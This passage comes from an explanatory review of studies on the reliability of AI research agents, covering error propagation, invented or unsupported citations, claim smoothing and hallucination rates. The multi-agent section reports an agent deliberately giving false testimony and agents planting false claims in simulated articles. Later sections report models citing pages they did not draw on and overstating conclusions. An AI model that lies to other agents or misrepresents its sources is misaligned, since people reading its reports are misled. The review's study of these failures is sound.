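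The direct evidence for the conclusion is weaker than it looks, though. For Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, the researchers linked errors into chains. In the first two, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain fell in the first third of the run. But early errors have more later errors to link to. If errors were spread evenly through a run and links joined random pairs, the earlier error of each pair would fall in the first third with probability:

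1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

The researchers also linked two false claims when one implied the other. Such a link shows that the claims agree, but both could have come from the same misread page. Testing whether the first caused the second would require removing the first and checking whether the second still appeared.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with much simpler tasks. Each task was a chain of tool calls in which one call's output determined the next. The models worked either from a correct record of the earlier steps or from their own record, mistakes included. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57.2% of its calls correctly with the correct record but only 17.9% with its own, so its earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by 69%. Larger models were affected much less. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy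 fell by 19%, and Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls, although the tasks may have been too easy to reveal its weaknesses.

Most of Llama 3.1 8B's loss came from carrying a wrong value forward, not from the model becoming confused. After a wrong call, it had no way to work out the right value, so every later call counted as wrong. When Noorain and colleagues gave credit for continuing correctly from the wrong value, the loss in accuracy after an error was about 15%. For another small model it was 32%, and both estimates are uncertain. The models often followed the rules correctly, but on wrong input, much as the snooker agent correctly looked up the wrong player.

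A model's own errors can also make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this effect in long sequences of simple steps. Asking models to check themselves did not fully remove it. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent steps helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, so it may matter less for current reasoning models.

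Evidence from full research runs is consistent with errors spreading from one step to later ones. Wang and colleagues had people mark the harmful errors in 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least one harmful error appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. Failed runs were also much more likely to contain several. But some clustering was inevitable because the annotators also marked later steps that relied on an earlier mistake as errors, and a hard question can cause several unrelated mistakes.

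Their results suggest that errors become harmful mainly when the agent makes a decision. Only 2.9% of search steps contained a harmful error, compared with 60.5% of the steps in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer. Following a doubtful lead was usually harmless until the agent treated it as fact.

Together, these studies show that early errors can spread and badly damage individual runs, but they don't establish what share of research agents' failures this causes.

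### Falsehoods passed between agents

When several agents work together, one may treat another's mistake as evidence. A lead agent that receives only summaries from its subagents can't see the page that one of them misread.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of three honest agents in which one or more had read a false passage. They used three open models and chose passages that were especially likely to mislead. With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than a majority vote among three agents that did not communicate. On questions of moral judgement, discussion was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than the vote, because the misinformed agent persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three agents had read the passage, discussion was sometimes more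 accurate than a vote, by up to 24 points.

The misinformed agent disagreed with the others far more often, which gave it more chances to change their answers. An agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenting agent's. In teams that voted after their discussion, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, with no significant loss of accuracy when the passage was true.

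A deliberate lie can do much more damage. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents each saw some of an object's moves and had to work out together where it ended up. The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, run with little or no reasoning before each answer. When all five agents were honest, a majority found the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one agent that knew the final location gave false testimony, the figure fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended in agreement on the false location, and most of the rest ended without agreement. The false testimony replaced a true report, so the missing evidence may explain part of the drop. Still, honest agents kept repeating the false account after the liar had left.

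A false claim can also reappear in later search results. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated networks in which some agents planted false claims in messages and web articles. Honest agents could accept and republish these claims, and their articles then served as further evidence for them, even after the agents that planted the claims had withdrawn.

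Errors increase less in teams that nobody is trying to mislead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) estimates that their error rates on whole tasks were about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. Teams with a verification step were better at containing errors than teams whose agents worked independently.

### How often agents correct themselves

Agents recover from many mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents operating computers and websites. Without outside help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in computer tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the flight search form, then noticed and went back. An error like this changes what appears on the screen, but a false fact in an agent's notes may produce no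 visible sign.

Fixing an error also doesn't undo what the agent has already built on it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) looked at financial modelling tasks in which an agent had made at least one error. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of these tasks but finished only 9% correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and finished 45% correctly.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) examined factual errors. Four open models first answered difficult questions from memory. The researchers then put each model's wrong answers back into the conversation as its own earlier replies and supplied passages from relevant documents.

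When the passages were on topic but lacked the correct answer, the model was more likely to repeat its earlier wrong answer if it had stated it confidently. Of the definite answers it then gave, 81.8% repeated the error after a confident reply, compared with 58.6% after a reply that called the answer a guess. Even when the passages contained the correct answer, a confident earlier reply lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points when the user insisted on the wrong answer instead.

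Two of the models could also run their own searches. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of correct documents found by 8.6 points but left accuracy almost unchanged. In a smaller test, the models often did not open the correct page even when it was the first result. Putting the decisive passage in the context, rather than an uninformative one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

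## What citations show and where they fail

In most AI research reports, the reader can find an agent's mistakes only by following the citations. A citation can fail at five points. The answer in the table cites a news article for the claim that Aldermoor's 2025 revenue was $400 million.

| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The link exists | No page has ever had that address. |
| The page opens | The newspaper has deleted the article. |
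| The page is on the topic | The article is about another company. |
| The page supports the claim | The article discusses Aldermoor's results but gives only its profit. |
| The model drew the claim from the page | The model remembered the $400 million from training and attached an article that happens to agree. |

Passing one test is only weak evidence that a citation will pass the next, because each step can go wrong for its own reasons. If a model copies an address from its search results, the link will probably work, whatever claim it is attached to. The page will probably be on the topic too, since the search tool chose it to match the query, but it may still not contain the $400 million figure. The tests also get harder to carry out. Software can quickly request a page, but checking for support means comparing every detail of the claim with the text. A reader can't test whether the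 model actually got the figure from the page, because the answer and the page look the same either way.

A claim can pass all five tests and still be false if the page is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability.

### Invented links and dead ones

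A model can write a web address like any other text, so it can produce a plausible one that has never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens. They used software to request the pages at about 23,000 links from ten systems' answers to the same set of research questions.

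They counted a link as non-working if the site returned an error or did not respond, except when the error was "access forbidden", which sites often send to automated visitors even when the page is fine. They then looked up each non-working link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they counted the link as dead, since the page had once existed, and otherwise they counted it as invented.

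| System | Links | Invented | Dead | All non-working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Both deep research agents | 15,430 | 10.7% | 5.5% | 16.2% |
| Eight models with web search | 7,839 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 6.8% |

Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for simpler systems, but Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects its rate. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, whose rates ranged from 3.0% to 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI lets its agent cite only pages it has visited, and that Gemini's agent may combine parts of several addresses, but they couldn't inspect either system.

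Dead links and invented links need different fixes. A dead link suggests that the system found a real page in an outdated search index, so a fresher index would help. Four of OpenAI's search models produced about 110 non-working links between them, and the archive had no copy of any, so those models apparently wrote addresses that no search had returned.

The archive is incomplete, however, so the method counts a real page's address as invented if the page disappeared before the archive saved it. This inflates the rate. The method also misses invented addresses on sites that block automated visitors, which lowers the rate. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but that is true only if the second error is more common.

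They also built a link checker, *urlhealth*, which sorts links into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. Three models could call it while answering 435 questions from experts in many fields, and replace any link that failed. The share of non-working links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results are very good, but a few bad links probably got through. A separate breakdown for GPT-5.1 lists 1.8% of its links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. The checker also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, usually because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 such links from an earlier run in a real browser, 89% led to working sites and 11% were dead.

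The model also has to act on what the checker finds. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. A model can also pass a link check by replacing an invented address with any page that opens. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

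Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied three of the tests to the same reports. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had each write research reports with citations. A program then matched each sentence to its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. The table shows six of these models.

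| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Of the 11 models, GPT-5.4 had the best links, but fewer than half its citations supported the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst links and the least relevant pages, yet did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on support. A reader who clicks a few of GPT-5.4's links and sees a relevant headline each time would get a much too favourable impression of the report.

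Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports a statement. A true statement fails if the cited page doesn't contain it, and so does a statement the judge is unsure about. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Many writers do cite this way, but if the citation was only for the last sentence, the earlier ones can be wrongly counted as badly cited. The true rate of bad citations may therefore be lower than these figures.

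When the researchers raised the limit on the agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links still worked and pages stayed on topic in at least 92% of cases. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload: with more pages in its context, a model mixes up which information came from which page. That is plausible, but a longer search may also lead the model to write more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

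*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial products as they stood on August 27, 2025, with 303 questions on debated issues and specialist subjects. Three of its eight measures concern the text: whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side, whether it does so with great confidence, and how much of it is relevant. Three concern the listed sources: how many the answer never cites, how many are unnecessary, and how many relevant statements have no support in any of them. The other two concern the citations.

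To calculate the citation measures, software splits the answer into statements and makes two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid shows which sources the answer cites for each statement. In the second, a language model marks which sources support each statement. A citation counts as correct if its cell is marked in both grids.

citation accuracy = correct citations / all citations

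citation thoroughness = correct citations / all marks in the support grid

In the researchers' example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and the support grid has ten marks. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% |
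| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% |

The researchers summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, although GPT-5 with ordinary web search falls below that range. The four older search products they tested scored between 39.8% and 68.3%. You.com's ARI listed about 199 sources per answer and cited nearly every source that supported a statement, but most of its citations were wrong.

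The figures for unsupported statements are harder to trust. For Perplexity's agent, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. But its reports averaged 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, and 58% of citations were accurate, which implies three or four correct citations per report. If the 97.5% figure is right, a report would usually have no supported relevant statements, so nearly all the correct citations would have to belong to irrelevant ones. The judge was also only moderately reliable. In a sample of 100, its verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with people's verdicts.

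### One citation for two claims, and two for one

A citation can support only part of a sentence. If an answer says that "Aldermoor's revenue grew from $400 million to $460 million" and cites only the passage with the $460 million, a reader who finds that figure there may assume that the passage also contains the $400 million figure.

Researchers can score this citation in three ways. It gets 100% if any support is enough, 0% if the page must support the whole sentence, and 50% if each claim counts separately. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, avoids this choice by giving its judge a separate label for partial support. It also instructs the judge not to count a failure to fetch a page as a contradiction.

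Correct citations can also be marked wrong when a claim combines several sources. An answer might cite both the annual report and the database for Aldermoor's 15% growth, though neither supports the figure alone. A strict judge who checked each source separately would mark both citations as wrong. Onweller and colleagues judged each cited page separately, as did Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, so some of the failures in their audits may be claims that correctly combined several pages. *CompareDR* lets several sources support a claim jointly.

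*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also accepts joint support, and examines where citations go wrong in three open research systems. In these systems, some agents search, others write notes with citations, and a lead agent produces the report. For each sentence that needed a citation, a language model checked whether the cited sources together supported it. The sources supported 58.7% of these sentences in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

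For each sentence that failed, the researchers compared the text with the material that the lead agent had received. If the lead agent had used that material correctly, they went back to the agent that wrote it, and so on until they found the mistake. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The agent wrote something that its material did not support.
- The agent relied on material that had no citation.
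- The agent had cited material but left out the citation.
- The agent kept some of the citations the sentence needed and dropped others.

The last type produces half-covered sentences. An agent that merges two notes into one sentence has to carry over the citations from both.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the lead agent, and about 70% of the lead agent's errors were citation mistakes, not unsupported statements. So the information was often in the system's notes even though the report's citations did not lead to it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of a note, which is useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, made more serious errors. About 95% were unsupported statements, and it repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it.

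Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q on a larger set of questions. In one, they gave the lead agent extracts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of properly cited sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The error-tracing method's verdicts also matched people's on only 76% of 50 sentences.

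### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Sometimes every citation gives some support and the conclusion still goes too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. One report concluded that building images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the token-based model's images, but a table in the same paper showed that model scoring lower than a version of Stable Diffusion on an automatic test.

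This citation would pass a check that looks for a supporting passage. For each main conclusion in a report, Singha Roy and colleagues instead had one model collect supporting passages from all the pages the report cited, and another look for passages that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table shows how many conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

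| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These models are much newer than those in the audits of links and support, so the problem has not gone away. The percentages cover only the conclusions a report draws from its evidence, where overstatement is most likely. They also depend on a language model's assessment of how much a missing qualification matters.

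The study also found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on the titles and extracts in its search results, which can leave out the limits of a finding. Singha Roy and colleagues think reading more of the pages would reduce smoothing. That may be true for a particular model, but it doesn't explain the differences between systems, since Luna was one of the two least affected.

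### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Others write both together, but the model may still draw the answer from its training and cite a page that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) named this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and distinguished it from ordinary citation errors. In their terms, a citation is correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to make it.

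A reader checking whether Berlin is the capital of Germany needs only a reliable page that confirms it, even if the model got the answer elsewhere. A citation's faithfulness matters more when the evidence is mixed. If the model answers from memory and then cites whichever page supports that answer, the citations make it look as though the search produced the answer, when contrary pages could not have changed it.

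Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents that did not provide the relevant facts, and asked the question again. When the new answer contained the same phrase, the model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases if the document was random, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

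The paper's summary overstates the result when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment shows that the model often cites a document because it contains matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from the model's memory, since the document that originally supported the answer could still be in the context. The 57% was also measured on documents the researchers had altered to attract false citations, so it is not an estimate for ordinary answers.

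In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) later tested more directly where answers come from. They took answers containing a date or number that was also in the retrieved passages, changed it to a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote the true date, 1037, and cited those passages.

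Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of such claims came from memory. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. So a citation was almost no help in telling where a claim had come from.

The rate depends on how the researchers changed the value. At first they had left the original in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it. Correcting this cut the rate for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change also mattered:

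| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to reject a 150-year change to an event's date, so the top row is probably the best guide to how often these models rely on memory when nothing looks wrong. Larger models store more facts and may rely on memory more often, but Abbas and colleagues tested none above 14 billion parameters, and their method covers only dates and numbers.

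Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims the model made from memory, using small programs that judge whether a passage supports a statement, but these did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model picking a page that agrees with the answer it remembers. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the altered passages gave different dates and a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, though, the page would also give 1037, and even a perfect check for support would pass the citation.

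Finding out where the claim came from then requires an experiment on the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) copied internal states from one run of a model into another to trace which internal components influence citations. According to Abbas and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model they studied used shallow rules of thumb to produce citations in parallel with the answer. By intervening on those components, van Dort and Heuss could make the model add missing citations and suppress false ones.

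## Measured error rates with search and other tools

Models that search the web usually make fewer mistakes than models that answer from memory. Published error rates for systems with search and other tools range from a few percent to more than 50 percent. Some systems are better than others, but much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as an error and which questions they ask.

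### Why the rates differ so much

The same set of answers can have a low error rate per claim and a much higher one per answer. The AI news site Aigazine reported that about 0.8% of claims from GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model OpenAI released in 2025, were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors are independent, responses with seven or eight claims each would be enough to produce this difference.

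The error rate also depends on whether researchers count false claims or unsupported ones. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test in which Google's AI Overviews gave the wrong answer to 9% of questions, while 61% of the overviews either gave a wrong answer or made at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

The choice of questions can matter even more. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. Their test, HalluHard, concentrates on details that few web pages cover and requires a citation for every factual claim. GPT-5's rate on it was 71.8%, also without search. Neither figure measures how often GPT-5 makes mistakes on everyday questions.

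### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult for models with search, because short factual questions had become too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search correctly answered 95.1% of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of such questions. That is close to the highest possible score, since about 3% of the set is thought to be faulty.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that the papers would have been in the models' training data. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had between 5 and 30. After each of the first two answers, a second model playing the user read the conversation and asked a follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns.

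For law, research and medicine, software judged the answers one claim at a time:

1. A language model picks out claims that have both a reference and content to check.
2. The software searches the web for evidence on each claim, up to five times, and stops early once it has enough.
3. It downloads the most promising sources in full, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
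4. A judge model decides whether the reference is real and whether its text supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the SimpleQA paper. But the paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed on content. A judge that saw only the paper's title or a search snippet could easily have missed the error.

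Because the test measures support, a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge read each response as a whole. It flagged responses that installed a nonexistent package, imported something a package does not contain, called a nonexistent function, or passed invented arguments to a function.

The paper gives results with search for only two models because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open models had no built-in search. The table shows hallucination rates in percent.

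| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine, where the models had done worst without search. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

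The average combines two different measures, the share of bad claims in three fields and the share of bad responses in programming. Without programming, 30.6% of Opus's claims and 45.7% of GPT-5.2's were hallucinations with search on. To save money, Fan and colleagues also used fewer than the full 950 questions, with 100 in each of the three text fields, and judged at most five claims per answer.

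Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making models report their sources accurately. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% without search to 7.0% with it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims with unsupported content, where the cited source did not contain what the model attributed to it, fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The citation audits found a similar gap between pages that were relevant to a claim and pages that supported it.

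GPT-5.2 may have had a higher error rate than Opus partly because of the sources it chose. It cited more research papers, many of which are mainly available as PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. Opus cited more encyclopaedias, which are ordinary web pages that it could read in full.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, which would raise the rate even if no errors carried over. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns because users' requests typically narrowed, for example from building a whole program to fixing one function.

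A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues helps explain why models make so many errors on obscure topics. They asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones. Models more often declined to answer questions about the invented items and more often made up answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest this is because invented titles don't appear in the training data, while obscure real ones appear just enough to prompt a guess.

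The judge also makes mistakes, so differences of a few points between models could come from the judging. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours each checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. In 87.9% of cases, the judge agreed with their consensus on whether the source supported the content, while the two people agreed with each other in 92.5%. An older automatic method, which reads search snippets instead of full texts, agreed with them in 81.8%.

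HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, but its error rates are broadly consistent with those in other tests. In DeepHalluBench, which also used difficult questions, research agents fabricated or misattributed between 22% and 32% of their claims.

Both models with search date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Without search, GPT-5 with reasoning had an average error rate of 64.8%, compared with 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking a few months later. Larger models also did better. Among the GPT-5 models without extended reasoning, the rate was 85.1% for the smallest, 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the largest.

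### Legal questions

Unsupported citations are especially dangerous in law, because a lawyer may build an argument on what a cited case supposedly decided. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from a Stanford study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. A language model wrote the other 50 from old California bar exams, and a law student reviewed its questions.

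In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that, the night before, the mechanic talked of visiting his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The model has to determine whether a court would admit this testimony and cite legal authority for its answer.

About a third of legal claims failed with search on. Search made less difference in law than in research or medicine, possibly because the models had already learned much of the law that such questions test. Without search, their failure rates were far lower in law than in the other two fields.

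More reasoning did not reliably lower error rates. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings, but it made more claims when it reasoned for longer. In the sample the researchers judged, capped at five claims per answer, Opus's bad claims rose from about 547 at the low setting to about 651 at the high one, although the rate fell slightly.

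These rates are for general models that search the open web. Specialised legal products search collections of cases and statutes, so their rates could be quite different. Magesh and colleagues tested such products in 2024, but those results are too old to describe current ones. Recent evidence from vendors is mostly praise. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, a research head at the legal AI company Harvey commends the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions but gives no error rate.

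### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi, which makes software for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. It typed SimpleQA questions into Google, took a screenshot of each overview and collected the passages it cited. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether the overview gave the correct answer, and its own checker, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited sources supported each claim.

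The main results cover 1,609 overviews from early 2026, when Google was using its Gemini 3 model:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Wrong | 137 | 9% |

"Correct" refers only to the fact the question asked for. If a question asks when a bridge opened, an overview with the right year counts as correct even if it names the wrong architect. The 91% therefore doesn't mean that 91% of overviews were free of false claims.

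Counting claims instead gives a better impression. Of the 4,876 claims in these overviews, 67% had support.

The 33% of claims without support are those a reader could not confirm from the cited passages, and they are not necessarily invented. Google's citations usually point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi used only overviews for which it could find all these passages. It gave its checker the passages, page titles and addresses, but not the rest of each page. As Webb acknowledges, Google may use other parts of the page, or sources that it doesn't show.

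Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025, which used Gemini 2, with those from early 2026. Only 158 questions produced usable overviews both times.

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

Press reports widely quoted the rise from 37% to 56% as a share of the correct answers, but it is a share of all 158 overviews. Among the correct ones, the share rose from about 42% (37/89) to about 60% (56/94). The reports therefore understated both figures but got the size of the increase nearly right.

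The increase is about 30 overviews, too many to attribute to chance, but the drop in wrong answers is only about eight and could be chance. Support might also have fallen because Google changed which passages it cites, even if Gemini made up no more than before.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That is a reasonable answer to the first complaint but not to the second. OpenAI built SimpleQA to be challenging, so the error rate on ordinary searches may well be lower than 9%.

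Oumi has a commercial interest in these results, and the post that reports them advertises its platform and offers readers free credits. HallOumi++ was not public at the time, so outsiders could not repeat the test with the same checker. Oumi checked a sample by hand, but the one it describes for HallOumi++ had only 25 correct overviews. The checker had no false positives on these and about 3% false negatives. The post's title also understates its finding, because 61% of overviews, not 50%, failed Webb's standard for a trustworthy overview, which is that it be correct and fully supported.

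### News and public information

Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) describes a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries each put 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time.

"Misrepresented" may be too strong a word to cover all of these problems. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions, but problems with accuracy in only 29%. So at least 24% of the answers had a significant issue of some other kind. The lower figure is the better measure of how often the assistants got the facts wrong, although it comes from one broadcaster.

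Two of the errors DW found were once correct. One answer identified Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz replaced him, and another identified Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte took over. Older news articles would support both claims, so a check against sources could pass them unless it also compared dates.

Full Fact had the same concern about outdated information when it began its own benchmark, which is separate from its test of false stories in circulation. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the responses by hand on accuracy, consistency, how current they were, openness about sources and uncertainty, and civic responsibility,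 which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims associated with the sensitive topics. However, chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. Several also gave one answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such answers are hard to score as true or false because they can be correct for a reader in London and wrong for one in Glasgow. Full Fact's overall findings do not include a single error rate.

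Daily testing can find errors that a single test would miss. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on four days out of five. One test will probably find a correct answer, while 70 daily tests would find about 14 errors. Most error rates in this area come from asking each question once, so they describe the average across many questions better than the reliability of any one answer.

### Developers' own figures

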